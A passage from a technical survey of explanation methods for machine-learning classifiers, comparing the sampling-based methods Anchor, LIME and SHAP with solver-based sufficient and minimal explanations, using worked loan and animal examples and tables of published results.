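| Re-arrest | Logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Re-arrest | Boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
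| Re-arrest | Neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Lending | Logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Lending | Boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Lending | Neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

Anchor's precision was 15 to 28 percentage points higher than that of LIME applied to every case. When LIME's threshold was tuned to match Anchor's precision, LIME covered more cases in five of the nine comparisons and Anchor in four. A real user could not tune the threshold this way, because it requires knowing the model's outputs on the test cases, and the best value varied from 67% to 91%.

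In two comparisons, Anchor's average precision fell slightly short of 95%. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers the sampled copies and not the test cases. The low coverage is a bigger limitation. For the neural network on re-arrests, the average rule applied to only one case in ninety. Showing users several rules helps if they overlap little. With boosted trees on the re-arrest data, ten well-chosen rules together covered about half of the test cases, compared with 4.8% for the average single rule. (Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a study with human users, which a later section describes.)

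Rules can become very long when a prediction is close to the model's decision boundary. One man in the income data had a predicted probability of 57% of earning more than $50,000. Anchor's rule for him has conditions on nine of his twelve features: he lives in the United States, has a low capital loss, is white, is a husband, is married, is between 28 and 37, is male, finished high school and has a blue-collar job. Ribeiro and colleagues explain that almost any change to this man's record would change the prediction, and say that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such cases.

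Some of the nine conditions look redundant, since a husband is by definition married and male. The rule may still need them to exclude impossible people, such as unmarried husbands, that Anchor's sampling can create. The published example doesn't include the precision of shorter rules, so we can't tell whether these conditions are needed for that purpose or whether the search added them unnecessarily.

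### Anchor on text

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) is the first theoretical analysis of Anchor. It covers the default software for text, which differs from the 2018 paper's method in two ways. The software replaces words with a meaningless placeholder instead of similar words, choosing each word outside the rule with probability one half. It also looks for the shortest precise rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage, because measuring coverage requires a collection of documents that may not be available.

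The proofs use an exhaustive search instead of the beam search. It considers every possible rule, keeps those with a precision of at least 0.95, and selects the shortest, breaking ties in favour of the most precise. The effects of Anchor's goal can then be separated from those of its search.

Because of this goal, Anchor can omit a necessary word if the text repeats it. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", Anchor returns both words. But if "very" occurs five times, the placeholder replaces all five in only one of 32 copies on average. The rule "good" then has a precision of 31/32, or about 0.97, so it passes by itself. With four occurrences, the precision is 15/16, or about 0.94, and the rule still needs "very". Lopardo and colleagues confirmed this switch between four and five occurrences in 100 runs of the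 default software. As with the solvent guarantors, the explanation omits something the model requires because the sampling rarely removes it.

Anchor's default software sometimes returns a rule containing a word that the model ignores, although Lopardo and colleagues prove that an exhaustive search with exact precisions never does. In 100 runs on a logistic regression model in which the word "indie" had a coefficient of zero, "indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent rules. The researchers suspect that the approximate search is responsible and note that such examples are easy to construct.

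They also measured how closely the default software matches an exhaustive search that uses sampled precisions. They calculated overlap as the number of words two rules share divided by the number of distinct words in the two rules combined. On restaurant reviews, which average 11 words, the overlap was between 0.87 and 1 for five models. On Yelp reviews, which average 133 words, it was 1 for the two simplest models and between 0.68 and 0.75 for the others. The exhaustive search took about half an hour on the restaurant reviews and more than 24 hours on the Yelp reviews. The approximation is therefore close for short texts but less reliable for longer ones, where an exhaustive check is impractical.

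Lopardo and colleagues show that, for linear models, an exhaustive search adds the words with the largest positive coefficients first, after weighting each coefficient by how rare the word is across documents. It stops when the rule is precise enough. The default software only partly follows this order. For a logistic regression model, the overlap between the software's words and the predicted words was 0.69 on restaurant reviews and 0.32 on film reviews. It rose to 0.82 and 0.59 for predictions with a probability below 75%.

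The difference arises because a confident prediction often stays the same when many words are removed, so many short rules qualify and the software picks one of them more or less at random. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), a shorter companion paper, states that the official software "is not designed to output the best anchor". A user who receives a single rule for a confident prediction therefore can't tell how many equally good alternatives there were.

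### Faster searches

Anchor can be slow because each step runs the model many times. Ribeiro and colleagues reported times of a few seconds to a few minutes in 2018, but large language models take much longer per run. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports an average of 513 seconds to explain how Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, classified one film review.

The MAnchors method reuses work from earlier explanations. Whenever it explains an input from scratch, it stores an intermediate rule that has reached a precision of about 0.8. If a new input is similar to a stored one, it adapts the stored rule by replacing each condition with the closest feature of the new input. For example, a rule that requires "best" in one review might become one that requires "nice" in another. The usual search then starts from this rule instead of an empty one and adds conditions until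 the precision is high enough.

| Task | Model | Anchor, seconds per input | MAnchors, seconds per input | Speed-up | Reduction in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Random forest | 8.51 | 4.02 | 2.11× | 54% |
| Income | Neural network | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.87× | 51% |
| Income | Boosted trees | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.76× | 46% |
| Film reviews | Random forest | 32.10 | 18.92 | 1.69× | 32% |
| Film reviews | Llama 3 (8B) | 513.06 | 58.70 | 8.74× | 87% |
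| Images | YOLOv8 | 61.34 | 31.91 | 1.92× | 47% |

The gain was greatest for Llama, where running the model takes most of the time. With another language model, Gemma-2-2B, explanations were 4.56 times as fast on one text dataset and 2.91 times as fast on another.

MAnchors finds rules faster, but the rules are longer. For Llama, the average length rose from 4.34 words to 5.39, while precision stayed nearly the same and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues attribute this to stored inputs that are not similar enough to the new one. The conditions taken from them fit the new input poorly, so the search has to add others to restore precision. Before the search begins, MAnchors removes conditions that contribute little, but it relies on a small sample to identify them, and the search itself only adds conditions. A stricter similarity requirement gives shorter rules, but the method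 then takes longer to build up a useful store.

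## Guaranteeing minimality, and why samples cannot do it

Anchor starts with an empty rule and adds conditions until enough of the sampled copies receive the instance's prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues instead start with all of the instance's features, which are sufficient because only the instance itself matches them all, and remove one at a time. They use a solver rather than a sample. A solver is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist.

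### The deletion algorithm

For a classifier f and an instance v, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Let S be the set of all features.
2. Pick a feature i that has not yet had its turn, and ask the solver for a counterexample to S without i. This is an input that has the instance's values on all the other features in S but receives a different prediction.
3. If the solver proves that there is no counterexample, remove i from S. If it finds one, keep i.
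4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had its turn, then return S.

For the loan applicant, who has a stable income, low debt and a named but insolvent guarantor, the algorithm makes four tests.

| Feature tested | Values still fixed | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable income | low debt, guarantor named, guarantor insolvent | Unstable income | Keep |
| Low debt | stable income, guarantor named, guarantor insolvent | High debt | Keep |
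| Guarantor named | stable income, low debt, guarantor insolvent | None | Remove |
| Guarantor insolvent | stable income, low debt | None | Remove |

The algorithm returns {stable income, low debt}, the applicant's only minimal sufficient set. Anchor's greedy search also kept the named guarantor.

In the third test, the solver receives this formula:

stable income AND low debt AND guarantor insolvent AND NOT ((stable income AND low debt) OR (guarantor named AND guarantor solvent))

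The first two conditions make the expression after NOT true, so the formula contradicts itself whether or not the applicant names a guarantor. The solver can prove this without trying the possible values.

The algorithm never has to retest a feature it has kept. If S without income has a counterexample, so does every smaller set without income, because fixing fewer values rules out fewer inputs. When the algorithm finishes, no remaining feature can be removed without making the set insufficient, so the set is subset-minimal. S stays sufficient throughout, so a user who runs out of time still has a correct explanation, though it may include unnecessary features.

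Most classifiers first have to be translated into a formula. For boosted trees, Ignatiev and colleagues write one rule for each path through each tree, giving the number that the tree contributes if the input passes the checks on that path. Further constraints add up the contributions for each class and make the class with the highest total the prediction. The formula can also exclude impossible inputs. If a table stores occupation as several yes-or-no columns, a constraint requires exactly one of them to be true. Another constraint could allow a guarantor to be marked as solvent only if the applicant has named one.

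In the small animal classifier from the first section, each of the seven classes has one tree that tests one feature. Giving milk adds 0.3615 to the score for mammals, and no other class can score more than 0.2853. For a bear, the algorithm therefore removes the other six features that the model uses and returns {milk}.

### Order and the smallest set

The result can depend on the order of the tests. Take a classifier that answers yes if

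(x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4 AND x5)

and an instance in which all five features are true. If the algorithm goes in numerical order, it removes x1 and then x2, because the other three features still guarantee the answer. None of those three can go, so the result is {x3, x4, x5}. In reverse order, it removes x5, x4 and x3 and returns {x1, x2}.

Both sets are subset-minimal, but only {x1, x2} is cardinality-minimal. The first feature the algorithm removes rules out the set containing it, so the algorithm must keep every feature in the other set. If it removes features in random order, it therefore finds the smaller set with probability 3/5.

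Two minimal sets can also be the same size but contain different conditions. Replacing the tail with "venomous" in the pit viper's minimal set of six conditions gives another minimal set, because venom raises the reptile score to 0.0290, and the amphibian score can't exceed 0.0079 even without a tail. Someone who sees one of these explanations can't tell from it that the other exists.

To find a smallest set, Ignatiev and colleagues use hitting sets. Every counterexample differs from the instance on some list of features. A sufficient set must contain at least one of them, since otherwise the counterexample would match the instance on every feature in the set. The method collects these lists, picks a smallest set that includes a feature from each, and uses the solver to check whether this set is sufficient. If it isn't, the new counterexample gives another list.

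In the five-feature example, the empty set fails, and so does each feature on its own. For instance, a counterexample to {x1} might change the other four features, which shows that x1 alone is not sufficient. The method then moves on to pairs and eventually tries {x1, x2}, which is sufficient. It stops there because it has already ruled out every smaller set. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features.

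### How hard the problem is

Looking for a counterexample is an NP problem. The search may take very long, but one run of the model can confirm a counterexample once it is found. The deletion algorithm needs one such search per feature. Researchers believe that finding a smallest set is harder, because it places one search inside another. The outer search looks for a set of at most k features, and the inner search checks that all inputs matching that set receive the same prediction. Problems of this form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ.

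*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) brings together results for different kinds of model. In the table, "hard" means at least as hard as every problem in the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem.

| Model | A subset-minimal sufficient set | A smallest sufficient set | A subset-minimal rule with a chosen precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-hard | NP-hard |
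| Tree ensemble or neural network | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP-hard |

Marques-Silva adds naive Bayes and monotonic classifiers to the models for which finding one subset-minimal set takes polynomial time. He also warns against reading "NP-hard" as "impossible in practice". Solvers for Boolean formulas routinely handle millions of variables, and he cites work in which exact explanations of random forests took less time to compute than heuristic ones.

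Ignatiev and colleagues measured how much longer it takes to find a smallest set than a subset-minimal one, using boosted-tree models with 50 trees per class and at most three checks on any path. On a German credit dataset with 21 features, subset-minimal sets had 9.0 features on average and took about 8 seconds to compute once Anchor had supplied a starting point. Smallest sets had 6.3 features and took 63 seconds. On four other datasets, with 9 to 15 features, the smallest sets were less than one feature shorter on average, and both kinds usually took under two seconds.

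### What a sample cannot rule out

Sampling can do part of the solver's work, because a single counterexample proves that a set is insufficient. One refused applicant with low debt but an unstable income, and another with a stable income but high debt, are enough to show that neither member of {stable income, low debt} is redundant. Proving that the set is sufficient is harder, because the claim must hold for every completion, meaning every way of filling in the other features.

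Suppose a set leaves 30 yes-or-no features free. We draw 5,000 random completions, LIME's default sample size, and all of them receive the instance's prediction. If a share p of all completions are counterexamples, the chance of drawing none of them is (1 − p)^5000, which is 5% when p is about 0.0006. We can therefore say with 95% confidence only that at most 0.06% of completions are counterexamples. There are 2³⁰ completions, about 1.07 billion, so up to about 640,000 of them could still receive a different prediction.

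A larger sample lowers this number but doesn't bring it to zero. If there were only one counterexample, finding it with 95% probability would take about 3.2 billion random draws, three times the number of completions, because random draws can pick the same completion more than once. Checking the completions one by one would take less computation.

For an unrestricted black box, certainty requires checking every completion. Suppose a method has tried all but one and found no counterexample. One possible model gives the instance's prediction for the last completion too, and another gives a different prediction. The two models' outputs match on every query so far, so the method must return the same verdict for both and will be wrong about one. Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, rule out measuring precision exactly from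 queries because the number of queries grows exponentially. At a million model runs per second, checking every completion takes 18 minutes for 30 free binary features and more than 36,000 years for 60.

Knowing that a model is monotonic can remove the need for all these queries. In a monotonic loan classifier, a stable income, low debt or a solvent guarantor can help an application but never harm it. To test whether some favourable values guarantee approval, we can set every other feature to its least favourable value and run the model once. If it approves the application, it will approve every other completion. For example, {stable income, low debt} is sufficient if the model approves an applicant with those values when every other feature, including the guarantor, is at its least favourable value. But the proof depends on knowing that the classifier is monotonic, which no practical number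 of queries can establish for an arbitrary model.

Researchers have developed several alternatives to running the deletion algorithm from scratch. They differ in the access they need and in what they guarantee.

| Approach | Access to the model | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Locally minimal rules | Outputs only, or the full model as a formula | Precision close to a threshold, with high probability |
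| Best short rule on a sample | Outputs only | A bound on the average error across instances |
| Compilation in advance | The full model | All subset-minimal sets |
| Repair of a heuristic explanation | The full model as a formula | A sufficient, subset-minimal set |
| Simplified neural networks | The network's weights | Sufficiency and minimality for small changes to the input |
| Sorting of contributions | The coefficients and the range of each feature | A smallest sufficient set, for linear models |

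### Rules that allow exceptions

A sample can support the claim that a rule has at least a certain precision. But adding a condition can lower precision. For example, the loan rule "guarantor named" has a precision of 0.85, while "guarantor named and insolvent" has a precision of only 0.25. The deletion algorithm assumes that removing a condition never raises precision, so it cannot guarantee minimality for such rules.

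Suppose we require a precision of 0.80 and start from the loan applicant's four features.

| Condition tested | Precision without it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stable income | 0.50 | Keep |
| Guarantor insolvent | 1.00 | Remove |
| Low debt | 0.90 | Remove |
| Guarantor named | 0.70 | Keep |

The algorithm returns "stable income and guarantor named". The income condition is redundant, because "guarantor named" reaches 0.85 by itself. Income seemed necessary in the first test only because the insolvent guarantor was still part of the rule.

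A second pass would remove income, but repeated passes can also stop too early. For example, an automatic check might accept a form if the guarantor's name and signature are either both present or both missing. One form in ten has a name and one in ten has a signature, independently. For a form with both, fixing the two fields gives a precision of 1. Dropping either one lowers the precision to 0.10, so at a threshold of 0.80 neither can be removed alone. Dropping both gives a precision of 0.82, because most forms have neither. The minimal rule therefore has no conditions, but removing one condition at a time never reaches it.

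Testing every subset avoids this, but the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Bassan and colleagues credit Arenas and colleagues with proving that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds subset-minimal rules of this kind, even for decision trees with independent features. Bassan and colleagues add that for neural networks and tree ensembles, again unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a rule within any bounded factor of the smallest size.

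The difficulty disappears if the explanation concerns the whole model. Bassan and colleagues average the precision over all instances, which measures how often two inputs with the same values on S receive the same prediction. For the loan classifier, this average is 0.505 with nothing fixed, 0.685 with the guarantor's name field fixed, and 0.775 with solvency fixed as well. They prove that the average never falls when a feature is added, so deletion again gives a subset-minimal set. This takes polynomial time if the inputs come from a fixed dataset and the model itself runs in polynomial time. However, the resulting set shows which features matter across the bank's applicants and does not explain any one applicant's approval.

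Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, accept rules from which no single condition can go, even if a larger group could. They remove conditions one at a time and estimate the precision at each step. One way of doing so is to draw random completions, which requires only the model's outputs. To estimate a precision to within ε, with a risk of error of δ, takes

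N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

completions. For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, this is about 4,600 per test, or 8,400 if twenty tests share the 5% risk. The other way is approximate model counting, in which a program estimates how many completions satisfy the classifier's formula. It is more accurate for precisions close to 1 but much slower.

The order of the tests also affects the result. In a three-feature decision tree from the same paper, the third feature alone reaches the required precision of 0.70. If the procedure tests that feature first, it removes the feature and ends with the other two. Izza and colleagues therefore rank the features by a sampled score and test the least important ones first. As printed, their procedure tests each feature only once, so in a case like the loan example it could leave a condition that a second pass would remove.

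In practice, the compromise seems to make little difference. Izza and colleagues report that in earlier experiments on decision trees, 99.8% of locally minimal rules were also subset-minimal. In their own tests on eight datasets with up to 216 features, the average rule length differed from that of the smallest rules by at most 0.2 conditions.

Allowing exceptions also makes explanations much shorter. Izza and colleagues required a precision of 0.95 for random forests on 17 datasets with 9 to 36 features. The average length fell from 12.3 features for sufficient sets to 3.2 on the German credit data, and from 21.5 to 2.9 on ionosphere, a radar dataset. The average computation took less than seven seconds on every dataset.

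They used model counting on small neural networks that distinguish two handwritten digits and whose weights and internal signals take only a few values. With a required precision of 0.99, explanations shrank from 19–30 pixels to 9–13. The average time ranged from 28 seconds to almost six minutes, and for one network 11 of 100 runs failed to finish. All these precisions refer to completions drawn uniformly from the whole feature space, most of which look nothing like real applicants or digits.

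### The best short rule on a sample

Koriche and colleagues also use a solver, but they apply it to a sample of random inputs and the model's predictions for them, so the solver doesn't need the model itself. The user sets a maximum number of conditions, k, and the solver looks for the rule within that limit that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. A rule makes a mistake if it applies to an input whose prediction differs from the one being explained, or fails to apply to an input with the same prediction.

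If the solver finds the best rule on m samples, its error over all inputs is within ε of the lowest possible error for k conditions, with probability 1 − δ, provided that

m ≥ (2/ε²) · (k ln d + ln(2/δ))

where d is the number of features. For 60 features, five conditions, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is about 19,300 samples. With 1,000 samples, ε would be 0.22.

Unlike a lack of precision, this error also counts inputs that the rule fails to cover. For the loan applicant, the rule "stable income and low debt" has no exceptions but misses everyone who qualifies through a guarantor, so it misclassifies 30% of applicants. The rule "guarantor named" misclassifies only 20%: the 7.5% who name a guarantor and are refused, and the 12.5% who name nobody and are approved. With k = 2 and a large enough sample, the solver would therefore choose the guarantor rule, although a guarantor played no part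 in this approval.

Koriche and colleagues show that, on average over instances, the share of exceptions to a rule is no greater than its error. They stress that this may not hold for a particular instance. If a rule applies to very few inputs, most of those inputs could be exceptions and still add little to the total error.

They tested the method on neural networks trained on 25 datasets with between 12 and 352 yes-or-no features, allowing at most five conditions per rule. On 20 of the datasets, fewer than 20% of the inputs covered by a rule were exceptions, and on nine of these, fewer than 10% were. The solver had 60 seconds for each explanation, after which it returned the best rule it had found. On 16 datasets the average time was at or very near this limit, so the solver usually stopped before proving that its rule was the best. The bound assumes that the solver has found the best rule,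 so it does not cover those results.

### Compiling all the minimal sets

A bank with time to prepare can compile its classifier into a decision diagram and use it to find every minimal set. Shih and colleagues do this by splitting the problem at the diagram's first feature, which is income for the loan classifier. They first find the minimal sets that guarantee approval whatever the income, and then those that guarantee it only with the applicant's own income, leaving out any that the first step already covers. They repeat the procedure at the next feature, and so on.

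The first loan applicant's guarantor is insolvent, so no set guarantees approval regardless of income. If income is stable, low debt is enough for approval, which gives {stable income, low debt}. The second applicant's guarantor is solvent, so the first step finds {guarantor named, guarantor solvent}, and the second step adds the set {stable income, low debt}.

Shih and colleagues prove that compilation is NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers. On four datasets with 15 to 22 features, their method found all the minimal sets for one instance in about 0.02 seconds once the diagram was compiled. One classifier predicted the party of US House members from 16 votes, and its diagram had 630 nodes. For one Republican, the diagram yielded 30 minimal sets, and the two shortest each contained nine of the 16 votes.

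### Checking and repairing a heuristic explanation

Ignatiev and colleagues also use the solver to correct explanations from LIME or Anchor. With one call, they check whether any input matches the explanation but receives a different prediction. If none does, the explanation is sufficient. The deletion algorithm can then start from the explanation's features instead of all features, and remove any that are redundant.

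If the solver finds a counterexample, the explanation needs repair. The repair runs the deletion algorithm on all the instance's features but tests those outside the heuristic explanation first, so the original features are more likely to be kept.

Suppose LIME selects a named guarantor and a stable income for the loan applicant. The solver finds an applicant who has both, but also has high debt and an insolvent guarantor, and the bank refuses this applicant. The repair first tests the two features LIME left out, keeping low debt and removing the guarantor's insolvency. It then keeps stable income and removes the named guarantor, which leaves {stable income, low debt}.

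For the pit viper, the repair kept two of the four conditions in Anchor's rule (no milk and no fins) and added four new ones. The repair is not guaranteed to make the smallest possible change. In several settings, finding that change is as hard as finding a smallest explanation.

With the boosted-tree models described above, the initial check took 0.05 to 0.17 seconds on average on four datasets and 1.33 seconds on the German credit data. A bank that already uses Anchor could therefore afford to check every explanation, provided that it has the model and a correct translation of it into a formula. (The next section reports how many explanations failed.)

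### Neural networks

A neural network is harder to reason about, since each test involves every neuron and an image may need a test for each pixel. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed up the deletion algorithm by first testing a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave alike and calculate how much error this could introduce. The merged network gives each class a range of scores that always includes the original network's score. If the lowest score for the predicted class is above the highest score for every other class, the set of pixels is sufficient for the original network too.

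They illustrate this with a network that has three inputs and two classes. With the second and third inputs fixed, the merged network gives the predicted class a score between 31 and 59 and the other class a score between 12 and 28. These ranges don't overlap, so the explanation can leave out the first input. With only the third input fixed, the ranges are 17 to 59 and 4 to 28. These overlap, but perhaps only because merging has widened them.

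The method then looks for an input that changes the merged network's prediction and runs the original network on it. If the original network's prediction also changes, the feature must stay. Otherwise, the method splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the test. In the example, splitting narrows the ranges to between 37 and 55 for the predicted class and between 8 and 22 for the other, so the third input alone is sufficient.

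In tests on three image datasets, the average time per image fell from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits, from 31 to 20 minutes for small photographs of objects, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. With time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively, the explanations contained 200 to 310 pixels on average, compared with 410 to 500 for deletion on the original network.

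"Sufficient" has a narrower meaning in these results. Bassan and colleagues let the pixels outside the set vary only within a fixed distance of their original values, because allowing every possible image would make the tests much harder. A set that passes could therefore fail to preserve the prediction if someone painted over the rest of the picture.

### Linear and additive models

For a linear model, we can find a smallest sufficient set by sorting the features. Suppose a bank gives 4 points for a stable income, 3 for low debt, 2 for a named guarantor and 1 for being an existing customer, and approves anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant with all four has 10 points, so they can lose up to 5 and still be approved. We release the features in order, starting with the one worth the fewest points. Releasing existing-customer status could lose the applicant 1 point, and releasing the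 guarantor as well brings the possible loss to 3. Releasing debt too would bring it to 6, so we stop and keep income and debt.

No smaller set will do, because releasing features in order of how much they can lower the score, starting with the smallest amount, releases as many as possible. This works because the amount one feature can lower the score doesn't depend on the others. The same reasoning applies to any additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each feature. The contributions can be nonlinear, as long as the lowest value of each is known. The reasoning does not apply to the original loan classifier, where the effect of having a guarantor depends on whether the guarantor is solvent.

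Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, extend the method to linear models that can abstain, for example by passing borderline applications to a human. When the model decides, sorting still finds a smallest set, in time roughly proportional to *n* log *n* for *n* features. When it abstains, the explanation must guarantee that the score stays between two thresholds. Released features could push the score up or down, and a feature that can lower it only slightly may be able to raise it a lot, so no single sorting order works.

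For these cases, they use an integer program that keeps the fewest features while limiting both the possible rise and the possible fall. This problem is NP-hard in general, but in tests on ten public datasets, including images of handwritten digits, solving it took less time than an earlier method that guaranteed only subset-minimal sets. Explanations of abstentions tended to be longer than those of decisions.

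## How the three methods compare with exact explanations

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues used their solver to check explanations from LIME and Anchor, in the first assessment of its kind. They used three datasets from the Anchor paper (incomes, re-arrests and Lending Club loans) and two from research on algorithmic fairness (Compas, on reoffending, and German credit records). They trained boosted trees on each dataset, with 50 trees per class. They then explained the prediction for each of the 15,467 distinct rows, once with LIME and once with Anchor.

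An explanation counted as too short if the solver found a counterexample. A sufficient explanation counted as redundant if it remained sufficient without one of its features, and as minimal otherwise. The table gives the results in percent.

| Dataset | Rows | LIME too short | LIME redundant | LIME minimal | Anchor too short | Anchor redundant | Anchor minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 5,579 | 61.3 | 7.9 | 30.8 | 80.5 | 1.6 | 17.9 |
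| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0 | 0.4 | 75.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Re-arrest | 3,696 | 94.1 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 99.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Compas | 778 | 71.9 | 20.6 | 7.5 | 84.4 | 1.7 | 13.9 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 85.3 | 14.6 | 0.1 | 99.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Across all rows, 61% of LIME's explanations and 64% of Anchor's were too short. About a third of each method's explanations were minimal, but most of those came from the lending data. The lending model is unusually easy to explain because one or two features usually determine its prediction.

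| Dataset | Features available | Anchor's rule | Subset-minimal set | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 12 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Lending | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Re-arrest | 15 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Compas | 11 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| German credit | 21 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

On the other four datasets, Anchor's explanations were too short more often than LIME's, although Anchor had been more precise than LIME in tests by Anchor's developers. One reason is that Ignatiev and colleagues set the number of features LIME reports for each row to the size of a subset-minimal set they had already computed for that row, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. On the German credit data, LIME could therefore name nine features on average, while Anchor named about two. Even with the right number of features, LIME chose an insufficient set for 85% of those rows.

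This help also explains why some of LIME's explanations were redundant. If LIME reports as many features as one minimal set contains, and those features are sufficient but redundant, the row must have another minimal set that is smaller. LIME's explanations were redundant most often on Compas and the German credit data, where the smallest sets were clearly smaller than the subset-minimal ones. On the lending data, the two sizes were almost equal and LIME's explanations were very rarely redundant.

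The percentages in the redundant columns understate how common redundancy was, because only sufficient explanations could count as redundant. On the German credit data, 147 of LIME's 1,000 explanations were sufficient, and 146 of those contained an unnecessary feature.

### Too short and padded at once

An explanation that is too short can also contain useless features. Anchor's rule for the pit viper from the first section has conditions on hair, milk, teeth and fins. None of the model's seven trees tests hair or teeth, so those two conditions have no bearing on the prediction. The rule also leaves out five features that the model uses: feathers, backbone, legs, tail and venom. The toad satisfies the rule, but it has no venom, which lowers its reptile score to −0.0445, below its amphibian score of 0.0079.

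A single counterexample is enough for the solver to reject a rule, so its verdict doesn't show how often the rule fails. This model is small enough that we can count the failures by hand. Anchor's rule fixes milk and fins, which leaves 32 combinations of the other five features, counting legs as a yes-or-no feature because the model checks only whether an animal has six. The model predicts "reptile" for three of the 32. If all combinations are equally likely, the rule's precision is about 9%.

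Model counting does the same for formulas with too many combinations to list. Narodytska and colleagues used it in 2019 to measure the true precision of Anchor's rules. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite that study in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (2022) among works that found shortcomings in heuristic explanations.

### Does it matter if the counterexamples are impossible?

Many of the 32 combinations describe animals that do not exist. Some have feathers but no backbone, and others have six legs and a backbone. If we exclude these two kinds, 16 combinations remain, and the precision of Anchor's rule rises to 19%.

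The main objection to the 2019 results is that a solver searches the whole feature space, including inputs that could never occur, for which LIME, SHAP and Anchor were never guaranteed to be correct. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, who argue for exact methods, also describe local methods as aiming to be valid for points close to the instance. Anchor also explicitly allows exceptions, so a rule can meet the usual 95% threshold and still have counterexamples.

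The 2019 figures are sometimes used to support stronger claims than they justify. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev tell a story about two friends who apply to the same bank for a loan. The bank approves one and refuses the other, but its AI gives both the same reasons, their age range and income range. They write that similar situations occurred up to 99.7% of the time for some datasets and models. That number appears to be Anchor's result on the German credit data, which supports a weaker claim. For 99.7% of the rows, the solver found some combination of values that satisfied Anchor's rule but received a different prediction. The combination need not describe a real applicant, and the experiment did not test whether Anchor would produce the same rule for that combination.

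Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured how much the impossible inputs matter. They started from 24 public datasets and grouped the values in numerical columns into four, five or six ranges, which gave 62 versions. They trained three kinds of model on each version: a decision list (an ordered series of if-then rules), boosted trees, and a binarized neural network, whose weights and signals take only two values.

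They then extracted background knowledge from the training data as rules that had no exceptions in that data, such as "if the relationship is 'husband', then the person is married". They checked the explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchor first against every possible input and then only against inputs that obeyed the rules. The table shows the average share of explanations that were sufficient, first without and then with background knowledge.

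| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchor | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

Background knowledge can only remove counterexamples, so a failed explanation becomes correct only if all its counterexamples violate that knowledge. This was true of about two-thirds of Anchor's failures, 77% to 88% of SHAP's and 27% to 43% of LIME's. The objection is therefore largely right about SHAP and Anchor, and less so about LIME. But more than a quarter of Anchor's explanations and 39% to 69% of LIME's still had counterexamples consistent with the background knowledge.

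SHAP's good results depend partly on how Yu and colleagues turned scores into sets. They included every feature whose score favoured the prediction, however small the score. A method that gives many features positive scores will therefore look reliable, because large sets easily pass the test for sufficiency. For the first loan applicant, whose guarantor is insolvent, SHAP and LIME both produce a set containing stable income, low debt and the named guarantor. That set is sufficient, but the guarantor is redundant. For the second applicant, whose guarantor is solvent, all four SHAP scores are positive, so the set contains every feature and is certain to be sufficient.

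The background rules are not perfect either. On unseen rows, the average rule had exceptions about 1% of the time. Yu and colleagues extracted nearly 2,000 rules per dataset, so on these averages an unseen row would break around 20 of them. The exceptions may cluster in a few unusual rows, but the rules still exclude some people who exist, and an explanation that fails only for those people counts as sufficient. The rules can also allow too much, because an extremely unlikely combination of values remains available as a counterexample if it occurs once in the training data.

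### From too short to too long

Restricting the inputs makes more explanations sufficient, but it also makes more of their features redundant. For example, suppose the bank records a guarantor as solvent only if the applicant has named one, and an applicant qualifies only through a solvent guarantor. Over the whole feature space, "guarantor named and solvent" is minimal. Once we exclude the impossible applicants, those with a solvent guarantor but none named, "guarantor solvent" is enough and "guarantor named" becomes redundant.

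Yu and colleagues found the same effect in their data. The table gives the average size of the smallest sufficient sets for four of the datasets, with and without background knowledge.

| Dataset | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 7.5 → 3.7 | 5.0 → 2.8 | 7.5 → 3.0 |
| Compas | 5.7 → 3.7 | 3.9 → 3.1 | 4.4 → 2.8 |
| Lending | 5.3 → 4.3 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 4.4 → 2.5 |
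| Re-arrest | 9.5 → 5.6 | 6.0 → 4.0 | 7.0 → 4.0 |

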